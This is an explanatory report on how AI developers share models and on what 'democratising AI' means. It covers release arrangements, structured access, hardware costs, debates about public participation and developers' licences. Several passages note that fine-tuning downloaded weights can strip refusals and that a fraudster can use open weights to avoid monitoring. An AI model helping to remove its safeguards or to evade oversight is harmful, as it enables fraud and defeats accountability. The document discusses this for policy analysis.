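# AI Democratisation and Model Sharing: What Governance Research Has Found

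## What it means to share an AI model

Sharing an AI model means letting people outside the organisation that built it use it, study it or change it. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google let the public query their strongest models but keep the models on their own servers, while Chinese companies such as DeepSeek and Moonshot let anyone download theirs. Advocates of wide access often defend it as "democratising AI", a phrase that covers several separate aims. Researchers in AI governance, the study of how companies and states direct the technology, try to work out how each way of sharing affects safety and the spread of benefits. These effects depend largely on which parts of a model are shared.

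### The parts of a model

Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and they determine how it turns a question into an answer. A large language model has hundreds of billions of them or more. Anyone who has the weights and the inference code, a small program for running them, can use the model on their own computers, copy it and fine-tune it, which means training it further on new examples to change its behaviour. A hospital might fine-tune a model on medical notes so that it learns their format, but someone else might use the same procedure to undo its training to refuse dangerous requests. In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) treat the weights as the part that matters most for governance, because they are the product of a very expensive training run and a stranger can alter them cheaply.

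With the training code, the training data and enough computing power, an outsider can rebuild the model or build a version with one component changed. The data alone allow a search for private records, copyrighted text and bias. Documentation includes technical papers, test results and accounts of how the developer gathered its data. Without it, users have little idea what the developer tested. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) divides what developers can share into access to the model itself, components for analysing its risks and components for replicating it. These groups overlap a good deal, since training data serve both analysis and replication.

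An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, whether or not its data and training code are public. The developer of a closed model does not release its weights. "Open-source AI" is a stricter label whose definition is still disputed. It also requires that people be free to use, study, modify and share the model, and that they know enough about its data and code to do so.

### From internal use to full release

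Seven arrangements cover most of current practice. They differ in what the developer can still see, alter and take back.

| Arrangement | Can monitor | Can change | Can withdraw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use only | All use | Everything | Everything |
| Selected partners | Each partner's use, if the model stays on the developer's servers | The model, its safeguards and the list of partners | Any partner's access |
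| Verified users | Use by people and organisations of known identity | Who qualifies, and for which tasks | Single accounts or the whole programme |
| Public hosted service | Questions and answers, usually by account | The model, filters and usage limits, without users' consent | Accounts, features or the model |
| Hosted fine-tuning | Also the examples that customers upload | Which modifications it accepts | Any customised version |
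| Downloadable weights | Download counts, but no use on private machines | Later versions only | Its own download page, but no existing copy |
| Weights, data and code | The same | The same | The same, and outsiders can retrain the model |

When a model is kept for internal use, outsiders know only what the developer chooses to show them. Solaiman's examples are Imagen, a Google image generator, and Gopher, a DeepMind language model, as the companies first announced them. Control still depends on keeping the model's files secure. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, prepared with the help of more than 100 experts, reported no known, confirmed public case of stolen weights as of December 2025, but warned that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the best-resourced attackers.

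Selected partners are often the first to get access in a staged release, in which a developer widens access in steps and watches for harm between them. On 26 June 2026, OpenAI gave its GPT-5.6 Sol model to about twenty partners approved by the US government, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 Sol to 20 government-approved partners in restricted preview*. The administration had asked for the restriction. OpenAI also cited a large step in capability and uncertainty about the risks of combining the model with other tools, as O'Brien (2026) reported in *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review*.

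OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public on 9 July (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 after US government approval*). Thirteen days is enough to catch some faults, but Solaiman estimates that substantial research on a system's social effects takes at least several weeks and sometimes years. A leak can also cut a stage short. Stability AI planned to offer its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service before releasing the weights, but the weights leaked after twelve days.

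For partners testing a model, how much access they get matters as much as whether they get any. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) distinguishes black-box access, where an evaluator sees only the model's inputs and outputs, from grey-box access, which adds a partial view of its inner workings, and white-box access, which gives a full view. Under this scheme, black-box testing might be enough for a minor update, and grey-box testing for a significant jump in capability.

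Anthropic's Mythos models show how a partner scheme can grow into access for verified users. About 150 organisations had a preview from April 2026, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic launches powerful Fable 5 model publicly*. By November, any organisation doing beneficial work in cybersecurity or biomedical research could apply. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable and Mythos are the same model, but everyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology, while verified organisations can apply for Mythos. A developer can offer two such versions only while it runs the model itself, because once the weights are public, anybody can try to turn the restricted version into the unrestricted one.

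A public hosted service reaches people through a chat window or an application programming interface (API), which lets other software send requests to the model. The host can intervene before the model answers. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it sent queries on some sensitive topics to a weaker model instead. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), this affected under 5% of sessions, some of them harmless. Control over access lets a host stop a fraudster in minutes, but it also lets the host, or a government directing it, cut off everyone else. Three days after the launch, a US government directive barred foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic disabled both models for every customer, as its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) announced. Access returned on 1 July, according to Moon's *US government allows Anthropic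 to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026).

Hosted fine-tuning gives customers more influence over a model's behaviour without giving them the weights. They upload examples, and the developer trains a customised version on its own servers. The developer can inspect the examples and delete the customised model. However, Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues note in *Beyond Release* (2025) that fine-tuning can override safety training even in closed models, and even when the customer means no harm.

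Once people have downloaded a model's weights, the developer cannot control their copies. Sites such as Hugging Face and GitHub can take a model down, which deters casual misusers, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that determined people can find copies elsewhere and that developers cannot make anyone install a fix. Licences also offer less protection than they appear to. Özcan and colleagues cite reports that Meta's models were used for Chinese military purposes, which the licence forbade. Cloud firms may provide some oversight, since many people use open-weight models through them and they can monitor and block their own customers. Delaying the release of the weights also gives developers a little time to reconsider. In *How to Think About Open Weight Models*, RedMonk, a firm of software-industry analysts, puts the usual gap between a model's launch and the release of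 its weights at 10 to 14 days for Chinese models and a hundred days or more for many American ones, but it attributes the delays mostly to commercial reasons.

In a full release, the developer also shares the data and training code, as the EleutherAI collective did with its GPT-J language model. The developer has little control left to lose by this stage, but outsiders can now check the training data and repeat the training with different choices, including unsafe ones.

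### Levels, controls and practical access

In 2023, Solaiman proposed a gradient of release to replace a debate about "open" and "closed" with six levels: fully closed, gradual or staged, hosted, API, downloadable and fully open. More open releases make outside audits and community research easier, but they also make misuse harder to control. When releases are more closed, a few rich companies gain influence over what the systems do and whose values they reflect. At several of the levels, a developer can also choose to restrict a system to approved people.

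Staged release fits awkwardly on this gradient because it involves moving through the other levels and can end at any of them. GPT-2, the 2019 OpenAI model that Solaiman classes as a staged release, ended up downloadable. The gradient also has no natural place for one model with two sets of safeguards. It is still useful for ordering the options, but a developer can't use it to decide how openly to release a model.

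In *Structured Access*, Shevlane (2022) argues for a limit on how far developers should share models, at least those with dangerous capabilities. He observes that a model is both information, in the form of a file that people can copy and inspect, and a tool that people can use without having the file. Developers worried about misuse had mostly asked which information to withhold. He argues that this question has no satisfactory answer for a technology with good and bad uses, because a user who knows enough for the good uses generally knows enough for the bad ones. Microsoft researchers ran into this problem with DialoGPT, a chatbot prone to offensive replies, which they published without the last piece of code that produces text. Users couldn't get any replies from the model unless they found substitute code online, which gave them full use of it.

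Structured access means letting people use a model while withholding the information behind it. It needs two kinds of control. Use controls govern who may use the model and for what. For example, OpenAI's early rules for GPT-3 generally allowed keyword extraction, prohibited spam, and required case-by-case review for social media posts. Controls on modification and reproduction stop people from removing the use controls. Shevlane considers ways to build such protection into downloaded models, such as a technique that makes a model's performance collapse if someone alters its weights, but he considers this difficult and prefers to provide access through the cloud.

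One objection to structured access is that it leaves the developer in charge. Shevlane replies that downloading a model lets people use it as they like but gives them no say over how others use it. He adds that wide availability often helps those who are already strong, since an employee, for example, cannot turn a workplace surveillance system on the boss. He would have governments or independent bodies set the terms of access. His reply shows that publishing weights is not enough to spread power, but it gives much less support to the idea that structured access would spread it. Officials did decide who got access to GPT-5.6 Sol, and OpenAI said that such a process should not become the long-term default, as O'Brien reported. That moved the decision from a company to a government without giving ordinary users any more influence.

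A later proposal, *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), would offer deliberately limited models to anonymous users, mid-tier models to registered users, and near-frontier systems only to vetted organisations, with full logging. Current practice is looser. Anthropic offers Fable 5.2 to everyone and relies on its safeguards rather than the vetting this proposal would require.

Both frameworks are about what a developer permits. In 2025, Solaiman and colleagues examined what people can do with that permission, and distinguished a model's availability from its accessibility. They divide access into resourcing (the hardware and money needed), technical usability (interfaces, software tools and the skill required) and utility (such as whether the model works in a person's language or can take in a long document).

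The gap is clearest in resources. Llama 3.1 405B is a Meta model with 405 billion weights that anyone may download. Stored at one byte per weight, it needs 405 gigabytes of memory and at least eight Nvidia H100 chips, which hold 80 gigabytes each and cost about $25,000 apiece in early 2025. The eight chips alone would cost about $200,000, before servers, electricity and staff. Running the model at its original precision of two bytes per weight, with room for the longest inputs, takes twelve chips, which would cost about $300,000.

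DeepSeek v3 needed eight larger chips, which cost $256,000 in total. DeepSeek's hosted service charged $1.10 per million output tokens (word fragments), so the same money would have bought about 230 billion output tokens. Models have grown since. Moonshot's Kimi K3, from July 2026, has 2.8 trillion weights, which at one byte each would fill the memory of 35 H100s. RedMonk calls it impractical to run locally.

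Open weights still matter in practice, because people can rent chips by the hour, and small models distilled from larger ones (trained on their outputs) can run on a personal computer. But because giant models are expensive to run, more people may be able to use a closed model with a free chat page than a giant one with public weights. Solaiman and colleagues stress that easy interfaces also help people with bad intentions. Their framework lists such gains and losses but leaves it to developers and policymakers to weigh them.

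### A hospital, a laboratory and a fraudster

Suppose a developer has trained a model about the size of Llama 3.1 405B. A hospital wants to use it to summarise patient records, a university laboratory wants to learn why it invents facts, and a fraudster wants it to write thousands of convincing letters from a fake health insurer. Each might get access to the model through a programme for verified users, a public hosted service, or downloadable weights.

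The hospital would probably pass verification, but it would have to complete some paperwork and send patient data to another company's servers. The public service doesn't require that paperwork, but its broad safeguards may block legitimate medical questions. Hugging Face had a similar problem while defending itself against stray OpenAI agents. According to RedMonk, leading hosted models refused its requests, and it used GLM, an open-weight model, instead. If the hospital downloaded a model's weights, it could keep its records on site and the model unchanged, so tests its doctors ran in March would still apply in September. But it would have to spend $200,000 or more on hardware, or sign a rental contract, and install every fix itself.

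A laboratory trying to verify something about a model might get deeper access than an ordinary customer if the developer finds its question interesting. Through the public service, it can only ask questions and read answers, and the model may change without notice during the experiment. With the model's weights, researchers can observe its internal activity, alter it and let colleagues repeat the work, provided they can get the chips to run it. They still could not trace an invented fact back to the text that led to it, because they would need the training data.

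If the host verifies users, the fraudster can't get access without a stolen login. The public service is easier to misuse than it looks, because a fraudulent insurer's letter reads much like a real one and a filter that judges single requests may pass it. The volume of requests could still reveal the scheme, and the host can then close the account. If the fraudster downloads the weights, there is no account to close, and fine-tuning can remove any remaining refusals. The download therefore mainly lets the fraudster avoid being watched, since a much smaller model might write plain letters just as well. If such models are already in circulation, this release has a low marginal risk, meaning that it adds little to what existing tools make possible. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cautions that many small additions can still add up to a large one.

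Reasoning of this kind can identify who gains and how, but not how much. For that, researchers have audited what developers publish, measured how far open-weight models trail closed ones, tested safeguards in experiments and collected records of harm. Others have counted downloads, estimated economic effects, surveyed the public, convened citizens to deliberate or reconstructed particular release decisions. There is also conceptual work on what "democratising" AI would mean.

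## What researchers mean by democratising AI

Technology companies use "democratising AI" to describe quite different promises. In 2016 Microsoft meant putting AI into every application people use. Stability AI meant letting anyone download and alter its image generator. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has called for a wide share in governing advanced AI, which neither Microsoft's promise nor Stability AI's requires. In *Democratising AI*, Seger, Ovadya and colleagues (2023) sort such promises into four senses: the democratisation of use, development, profits and governance. They draw mainly on what AI companies say, because those companies have much influence over all four.

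### The four senses

Democratising use means making AI easier for many people to use. The main goal is to spread its benefits, from entertainment to help with coding. Some of these could reach people who now go without, such as medical advice for someone far from a clinic or help drafting a formal complaint for someone with little schooling. Developers also learn from wide use, because they see misuses they had not imagined in their own tests. They can widen use by lowering prices, simplifying interfaces and helping people fit models into existing work, though some regions need better internet connections first.

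Democratising development means bringing more people into the design and building of AI. Supporters expect faster progress and more outsiders checking for faults. They also hope for products that suit more of the world. Emad Mostaque, as head of Stability AI, said that nobody knows what is best for people in Vietnam except the Vietnamese. Methods include sharing models, granting computing power, running training courses and providing tools that need no programming. Some projects also need a coordinator. The startup Hugging Face, with French government money, organised more than 1,000 volunteers, who built the language model BLOOM in a year. It worked in 46 languages. Seger and colleagues doubt that faster progress is always good, since laws and safety measures may not keep up.

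Democratising AI profits means distributing them widely, to narrow the gap between rich and poor countries or to support people who lose their jobs to automation. This is separate from giving people access to AI, because a company can offer everyone a free product while its shareholders keep the profits. Companies could donate voluntarily or sign a Windfall Clause, a binding promise to donate part of any extremely large profits. States could also tax companies and use the money to pay a basic income.

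Democratising governance means giving the people whom AI affects more influence over decisions about it, such as whether to release a model and how much risk to accept. One reason to do this is to stop a single company from making a rash choice for everyone. Seger and colleagues compare this risk to BP's cost-cutting, which led to the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill. They also hope that democratising governance will spread harms and benefits more fairly and provide a way to handle questions that cultures answer differently. The aim is legitimacy, meaning that people can accept the process as fair even if they dislike the decision.

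Legislatures and regulators can do some of this with few new institutions or procedures, but their authority stops at national borders. Standing bodies such as the Partnership on AI bring together companies, academics and campaigners from several countries, but the Partnership's agreements on generative AI are not binding. Participants in open consultations are mostly self-selected, which weakens any claim to speak for everyone else. Seger and colleagues see more promise in panels chosen by lottery to mirror the population.

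A single release can advance some of these aims and not others. When Stability AI published Stable Diffusion, it greatly widened use and development. But the company alone decided to release it, and people who had no say had to live with the fake images that others could now make of them.

### Whether access has value of its own

Seger and colleagues regard the first three senses as forms of access to AI tools, to the work of building them and to the profits. They argue against calling such access democratic because the word suggests a decision that the people affected would endorse, and those people might well prefer a restriction. Democracies already restrict some medicines and regulate laboratories that handle dangerous materials, and few citizens think this undemocratic. Making a model available to everyone overrides a public that would choose to restrict it. Wider access therefore gets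 its democratic value from the preferences of the people it affects, and governance takes precedence when access and governance conflict. Seger and colleagues would call wider access "broad accessibility" and reserve "democratisation" for governance.

Restricting who can use an AI tool can be compatible with spreading its benefits widely, as with tools for drug discovery. Few people besides pharmaceutical researchers would gain much from using such a tool directly, but someone could repurpose it to find new toxins for chemical weapons. A well-informed public might reasonably limit it to approved laboratories. Most people would lose little, because patients can benefit from a new medicine without using the software that found it.

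Even here, a restriction is only as democratic as the process used to choose it. If the developer draws up the list of approved laboratories, it might leave out a small team working on a tropical disease, and that team would have nobody to appeal to. The example is also unusually easy, because the tool has one grave misuse and few beneficiaries, who are simple to identify. A general language model has hundreds of millions of users and many possible misuses, most of them far less serious than a chemical weapon, so a public could have equally good reasons to favour wide access to it. The drug tool example shows that access and collective choice can conflict, but not how often they do.

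Seger and colleagues write that wide use and development, alone, "holds no moral value". That seems too strong. If a free diagnostic tool saves somebody's sight, it does good whether or not an assembly approved it. The assembly can add the authority to decide whether such benefits justify the risks to other people. New Global Politics's essay *Democratizing AI* makes the milder claim that access at best partly realises democratic ideals, which centre on a fair and equal procedure for deciding matters of public concern. This claim is enough to show that a company cannot call a release democratic merely because many people can download the result.

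### How AI researchers use the word

Researchers, like companies, use the word loosely. For *Understanding "Democratization" in NLP and ML Research*, Subramonian, Gautam and colleagues (2024) searched for words containing "democra" in papers from three leading machine-learning conferences and the main archive of research on language technology, up to November 2023. They found 4,203 sentences, then removed names of political parties, examples from datasets and other stray uses, partly with software and partly by hand. This left 916 excerpts from 506 papers whose authors used the word as part of their own argument.

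Of the 506 papers, the largest group, 213, spoke of democratising something. Within that group, 59% did not say what would bring this about, and 75% gave no goal for it. The causes named were often savings in computing power, time or money, and the usual goals were wider access and use without expertise. Papers that mentioned democracy in other contexts came closer to its ordinary meaning, discussing debate, deliberation and decision-making. Few of the 506 drew much on other disciplines. No work from outside computing, mathematics and linguistics was cited in 181 of them, and another 88 cited only one such work.

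The reliability of these figures depends on how the team labelled the excerpts. Two researchers independently sorted them into themes and agreed almost every time on the themes that authors stated explicitly, with a kappa of 0.97 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance). They agreed much less, at 0.35, on which of 110 finer concepts an excerpt invoked. They defend this score by arguing that chance agreement is unlikely with so many concepts, but kappa already accounts for chance. Only one researcher coded the causes and goals, so the 59% and 75% could shift somewhat with a second reader. The overall finding looks safer, because the team also read 30 of the papers in full and found none whose authors considered what they were democratising or planned how to do it.

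Counting a keyword is a good way to learn how authors use it, and these authors mostly used "democratisation" to mean access. The method is much weaker evidence of what they think about public control. It misses researchers who write about "participation" or "public oversight" without using the keyword, and a researcher who praises cheap training as democratising may have richer views that do not fit in a technical paper. The count also does not show whether the cheaper training changed who had power.

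It also leaves out everyone who does not publish in these places. Jacobin's *Don't Just Nationalize AI. Democratize It* (2026) uses the word in nearly the opposite way. Published after the US senator Bernie Sanders announced he was working on a plan to put half of the largest AI firms into public ownership, it argues that even this would not guarantee democracy, since elites could keep control of a state-owned company. The technology industry still uses the narrower meaning. According to *AI Narrative Breakdown* (2026), "democratisation" there means broad access for businesses, with no control by the communities that live with the results.

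### When wider access deepens inequality

A company that uses "democratising AI" to mean only wider access might still reduce inequality by providing that access. The philosopher Ting-an Lin examines this possibility in *"Democratizing AI" and the Concern of Algorithmic Injustice* (2024). Lin builds on Iris Marion Young's account of structural injustice, in which many people follow ordinary rules and together leave some groups with undeserved burdens and others with unearned advantages. For example, an engineer uses the best data available, a hospital buys the software, and a doctor follows its advice. In this way, one algorithm that many US hospitals used led to Black patients receiving less care than they should have. Nobody involved needs to intend this harm, and each additional hospital that adopts the software adds to it.

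Wider use of AI can do a lot of good. Health workers in India, where eye doctors are scarce, have used a Google system to screen patients for diabetic eye disease. But the number of users would not show whether such a system reduced inequality. Lin distinguishes formal access, where no price or permission stands in the way, from substantive access, the ability to use the tool. Solaiman and colleagues similarly separate availability from accessibility. Lin adds that people who distrust new technology may avoid even a free tool that they could easily learn to use.

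Opening up development brings other risks. If many developers start from the same pre-trained model, its faults can harm the same person in several applications. A job applicant might get the same unfair rejection from ten employers whose software looks unrelated. Researchers call this shared dependence algorithmic monoculture. Lin also worries about energy use, since more AI projects do more environmental damage, which tends to fall on people who are already badly off.

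Neither problem is specific to open-weight models. Businesses that rely on one hosted model share its faults too, and they have less freedom to retrain it. Adapting an existing model takes far less energy than training a new one, so sharing weights could reduce energy use if it replaced training from scratch, or increase it if it mainly led to extra projects.

Lin expects more from participatory design, in which future users and other affected people help decide what a system should do. Apple once launched a "comprehensive" health-tracking app that could not record menstrual cycles. A design team with more women would probably have noticed the omission. But companies tend to consult people piecemeal and give them no power over decisions. Lin prefers projects like Mozilla's Common Voice, in which volunteers record and check speech in more than a hundred languages. Their work improves the data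 that developers build on, whereas sharing an existing voice dataset would only spread its gaps to more products.

Lin warns of "democracy washing", where a company describes a price cut, a model release and a public consultation all as "democratisation". These affect the distribution of power differently, but people may overlook the differences because the word is the same and has a good reputation. This can happen even if the company doesn't intend to deceive. Lin would still keep all the labels that Seger and colleagues want to retire, provided that speakers make clear which sense they mean. This is a modest condition, but the count by Subramonian and colleagues suggests that few researchers meet it. Lin's cases show that wider access can entrench a hierarchy, but not how often it does, which probably varies with the product.

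### Objections to broad participation

Democratising AI can mean giving more people a say in decisions about it, as well as access to it. In *Against "Democratizing AI"*, Himmelreich (2022) opposes broad and direct participation in these decisions, from a system's design to its deployment. He argues that such participation answers no real demand for legitimacy, duplicates existing institutions, and uses up resources in ways that lead to injustice. He also considers it morally short-sighted and the wrong response to the injustices that prompt calls for it.

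In *Don't Give Up on Democratizing AI for the Wrong Reasons*, Zimmermann, Zeppa and colleagues (2025) defend the wider idea and warn against dismissing it too early. They identify eight sceptical arguments that seem plausible at first but that they consider misconceptions, though they grant that democratisation may have drawbacks. Himmelreich's objections need separate answers, and some are much stronger than others.

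People can reasonably demand a say in an arrangement that coerces them, pervades their lives or makes them cooperate under common rules. A chess program does none of this, so its design doesn't need a public vote. Software that allocates hospital care is different because patients can't easily opt out of it. Releasing model weights that make fraud much easier is also different, because the victims never chose the model. Himmelreich's first objection works against calls for public participation in every decision about AI, but not in decisions like these.

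The complaint about duplication is fair where a new national body would repeat the work of a parliament or regulator, but weak where it would fill a gap. Seger and colleagues partly agree with the complaint, since they list existing institutions among their own methods. But a national parliament represents only its own citizens, while a downloadable model reaches people everywhere. Lin adds that industry can capture a regulator, which then serves companies more than the public. A new body could also be captured, although a panel chosen by lottery and disbanded after its report may be harder to lobby than a permanent agency.

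Himmelreich's concern about the time and money that participation requires is well founded. Long meetings favour people with plenty of both, so a process meant to include the poor can give more influence to people who are already well off. Paid panels reduce this problem, but they replace broad participation with a small sample. Seger and colleagues acknowledge that large public exercises are cumbersome and expensive, and AI practitioners have told interviewers that limited time and money kept them from involving people as fully as they had hoped. Every model involves thousands of design choices, so the public can take part in only a few of them.

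His objection that the public is morally short-sighted is harder to settle. Members of the public may focus on vivid dangers and overlook less striking ones, or neglect people who aren't taking part. Company engineers have blind spots too, as Apple's health app showed. Lin cites the view that diverse groups notice more kinds of risk, and studies in which structured deliberation helped participants overcome their individual biases. A particular public process should therefore be compared with whoever would decide without it. On present evidence, the objection is a reason to give participants good information and time to think, but hardly a reason to exclude them.

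The last objection, that participation is the wrong remedy for injustice, depends on the kind of democracy involved. As Lin reconstructs the argument, Himmelreich relies mainly on conceptions of democracy that centre on competitive elections or on adding up preferences fairly. A majority can easily outvote the minority that an unfair algorithm harms. Lin replies that panels can do better when members hear evidence and discuss it with the help of moderators, at least if someone acts on their conclusions. This answers the worry about crude voting, but even an excellent procedure can produce an unjust result. People who want democratisation in order to make AI fair therefore also need rights and courts that protect those who lose the vote. The objection is weaker against those who want democratisation for the sake of legitimacy.

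The disagreement is narrower than the titles suggest. Himmelreich wants to make the administrative and executive parts of government more democratic, rather than leave AI to the companies. This could mean, for example, requiring a regulator to publish its reasons and answer to elected representatives. The open question between him and the supporters of participation is which decisions need more than that.

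### Accounts that start from power

Some scholars define democratic AI by its effect on power. Nasi (2026), in *When is AI democratic?*, calls AI democratic when it helps to redistribute power and makes relations between people more equal. This standard covers both how people make AI, including who owns and governs it, and what AI does in fields such as education and healthcare. AI could meet the standard in how it is made but not in what it does, for example if volunteers built an open-weight model together and a landlords' association used it to screen tenants. The tenants would gain little from downloading the model themselves, as in Shevlane's example of workplace surveillance.

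Nasi's test reveals harms that counting users would miss, but it is hard to apply. A model can strengthen small firms against large ones while weakening workers against both. It can also shift power in unwelcome ways, such as from a bank's customers to the people who defraud them. Deciding which power relations matter most is again a question of governance.

*A People's AI* (2026) proposes AI projects that grow out of a local community's own strengths and needs and stay under its control. It objects that developers pay little regard to local knowledge and meaning, and that keeping a "human in the loop", someone who takes part in or checks a system's work, does little for grass-roots democracy. Maas and Moreno Inglés, in *Beyond Participatory AI* (2024), also want more power for the people AI affects, but they stress that this requires legal, economic and political arrangements. A company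 can listen to a community and then ignore what it says, unless a contract, a law or a share of the ownership prevents this.

Community control is easiest to imagine for a small system, such as a translation tool for one language. *AI Narrative Breakdown* calls it illusory for large language models, which take so much expertise, organisation and energy that only powerful bodies can build them, much as only such bodies can run a nuclear power station. Open weights weaken this argument a little, because a community can adapt a model it could never have trained, though it would still depend on the developer for the next version. The nuclear comparison also leaves room for public control, because elected governments can own a nuclear plant, license it or shut it down, even though few people can operate one. This is why Jacobin puts so much emphasis on who governs a publicly owned AI company.

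The political theorist Mark Warren counts a political system as democratic if it gives the people it affects real power to take part, turns their separate views into a common agenda, and can carry out what they decide. Voting serves some of these functions, while deliberation, protest and the freedom to leave serve others.

In a hypothetical neighbourhood, residents share solar power and agree to have AI schedule electric car charging on a first come, first served basis. A year later most of them would rather give doctors priority, but only the supplier can change the software to allow this. Every resident has access to the system, but they have lost control of it. The example also shows why it is hard to separate broad rules for the public to set from details for experts to handle, since a technical detail determined which rules the public could choose.

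### The conflict between access and collective control

If an affected public wants to restrict a model, wide access and collective control conflict. The public can lift a restriction later, but it can't recall the model's weights once they are released. This favours caution where the possible harm is grave. However, people go without the model's benefits while it is restricted, and a temporary restriction can easily become permanent.

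Restrictions on access to AI also have to work in practice. Google published a technique for making new images of a particular subject but withheld the code to prevent misuse. Within 11 days, one person had published a version for Stable Diffusion. Meta limited the weights of its first LLaMA language model to approved researchers, but the weights leaked about a week later. Seger and colleagues conclude that people should judge a release policy by its likely effects rather than its stated intent. A public vote to keep a model closed would achieve little if the weights leaked the following week.

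Keeping a model closed doesn't put it under collective control either. *AI Narrative Breakdown* quotes an early OpenAI message that everyone should benefit from AI once it exists, "but it's totally OK to not share the science". OpenAI was promising benefits while leaving itself to decide what they are and who receives them. The public had no more say in that decision than in Stability AI's decision to publish.

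Collective control of AI requires outside researchers to be able to examine models, because citizens and regulators cannot sensibly decide how risky a model is if its developer is their only source of information. Structured access can allow this without a public release, provided that someone other than the developer chooses the researchers. Open weights offer a different protection: a hospital that can run its own copy of a model can leave a provider whose terms it dislikes, and the possibility of losing customers puts some pressure on the provider. A public that cares about control might therefore want weights to be open for most models and closed for a few dangerous ones.

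Spreading tools and skills still gets the most attention. The Collective Intelligence Project's *Four Approaches to Democratizing AI* argues that very little progress is possible without matching investment in shared benefits and governance. *Democratic AI Is Possible* (2025) proposes "Democracy Levels" for tracking progress in such governance.

All of this assumes that it is clear who "the public" is. Seger and colleagues mean the people affected by a decision, and for a powerful model those people live in every country. When the US government barred foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the users who lost access had not elected that government. When a company publishes weights with its own government's approval, people in other countries bear some of the risk without having had a vote. A lottery could in principle select a panel from the whole world, but no world government exists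 to carry out the panel's decisions.

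## How developers differ in what they release

Hedlin (2026) points out in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* that most of the capable open-weight models are Chinese. Developers within each country still vary a lot in what they release. Several American companies publish weights for smaller models, and some Chinese companies have begun to attach conditions to their largest ones. Of the 96 models that RedMonk tracks, 51% are open in some form.

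### Eleven developers compared

The table shows how people can get each developer's strongest models, which weights it publishes and on what terms. MIT and Apache 2.0 are standard software licences that allow almost any use. The last column builds on Lambert's (2026) distinction in *Open Language Models* between releasing weights alone and releasing training data and code as well.

| Developer | Access to its strongest models | Open-weight models and their terms | What outsiders can download |
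|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Fable: public hosted service. Mythos: verified organisations | None | No weights |
| OpenAI | Public hosted service, with registration for the models best at hacking | gpt-oss: Apache 2.0 and a usage policy | Weights |
| Google | Gemini: public hosted service | Gemma: smaller models distilled from Gemini | Weights |
| Meta | Muse Spark 1.1: hosted service. Weights planned for version 1.2 | Llama: Meta's own licence. Muse Glimmer: announced under Apache 2.0 | Weights |
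| DeepSeek | Downloadable | DeepSeek models: MIT for R1 | Weights |
| Moonshot | Downloadable | Kimi K3: stricter terms than Kimi K2 | Weights |
| Z.ai | Downloadable after a delay | GLM-5.3: Z.ai's own licence. GLM-5.3-Flash: MIT | Weights |
| Alibaba | Downloadable | Qwen 3.8-Max: commercial limits on the largest size, Apache 2.0 on a small one | Weights |
| Thinking Machines | Downloadable | Inkling | Weights |
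| Nvidia | Downloadable | Nemotron: open licences, including one written for AI models | Weights and much of the data |
| Allen Institute for AI | Downloadable | OLMo: Apache 2.0 | Weights, data and code |

The Allen Institute, a nonprofit, is the only one of the eleven developers that routinely publishes everything needed to rebuild its models. Commercial developers usually release only the weights. These let a rival sell access to the same model, and a rival that also had the training data and code could train a successor to it.

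Anthropic, the only developer in the table without an open-weight line, says its main concern is that downloaded models have no guardrails. RedMonk reports this but also sees a commercial motive. OpenAI acknowledges the same danger in its gpt-oss models, which determined attackers could fine-tune to get past refusals, but it released them after testing what such attackers might achieve. In June 2026, the month a US directive cut foreign nationals off from Fable 5, Z.ai advertised the licence of GLM-5.2 as having "no regional limits", in an announcement that SemiAnalysis quotes.

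Nvidia gives its reasons in *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, an open letter that 235 companies had signed within about a week. The signatories argue that outsiders can't see how closed models fail, and that relying on a few of them creates single points of failure. They say open weights let many more people look for weaknesses and build protections. OpenAI and Google signed a day after the letter appeared. Both keep their strongest models closed, but a company can oppose a ban on open weights without wanting to publish its own.

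RedMonk calls open weights "a tactic, not a business model". Nvidia sells the chips that people need to run large models, while Google and Alibaba can use their models to attract customers to their cloud services. Moonshot and DeepSeek have no comparable business to pay for their models, though Chinese state funds support both. This is RedMonk's reading of the companies' interests, but it fits the pattern in the table better than safety concerns alone do. Concern about misuse would not explain why Google gives away small models but rents out large ones, while Alibaba publishes both.

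Several developers have also changed course. OpenAI withheld GPT-2 for nine months before publishing it, kept GPT-3 closed, and returned to open weights with gpt-oss in 2025. Meta became known in this field for Llama, then launched Muse Spark as a closed model, described at the time as unsuitable for open sourcing. According to *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (MacCarthy, 2026), by August 2026 Meta planned to release the weights of version 1.2. It had also announced Muse Glimmer, a smaller model distilled from Spark, but then announced a newer version before releasing the first one's weights. In October, Lambert listed Muse beside Llama as an open-weight family. Anyone who builds a product on an open-weight model can keep using that version indefinitely, but has little assurance that the next one will also be open.

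### What licences allow

Some downloadable models come with restrictions on their use. Developers who write their own licences usually aim these restrictions at large companies and competitors. Meta's Llama licence requires any company with more than 700 million monthly users to ask for separate permission. Moonshot released Kimi K2 under the MIT licence, but added a requirement that products with over 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue display the model's name. Even people who follow these releases closely disagree about how to label such licences. RedMonk doesn't count K2's licence as open source and describes the terms for Kimi K3 as more restrictive still, but Keenable's *Thirteen open-weight models over 30B now ship permissively* (2026) lists K3 as permissively licensed.

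Z.ai released GLM-5.2 under the plain MIT licence but tightened its terms for GLM-5.3. The newer licence copies the MIT text almost word for word, according to noze's *GLM-5.3*, but adds a condition for businesses that give third parties access to run or fine-tune the model. A cloud company that rents the model to hospitals would have to meet this condition, but a hospital that runs it on its own servers for its own staff would not. The licence for the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash has no such condition.

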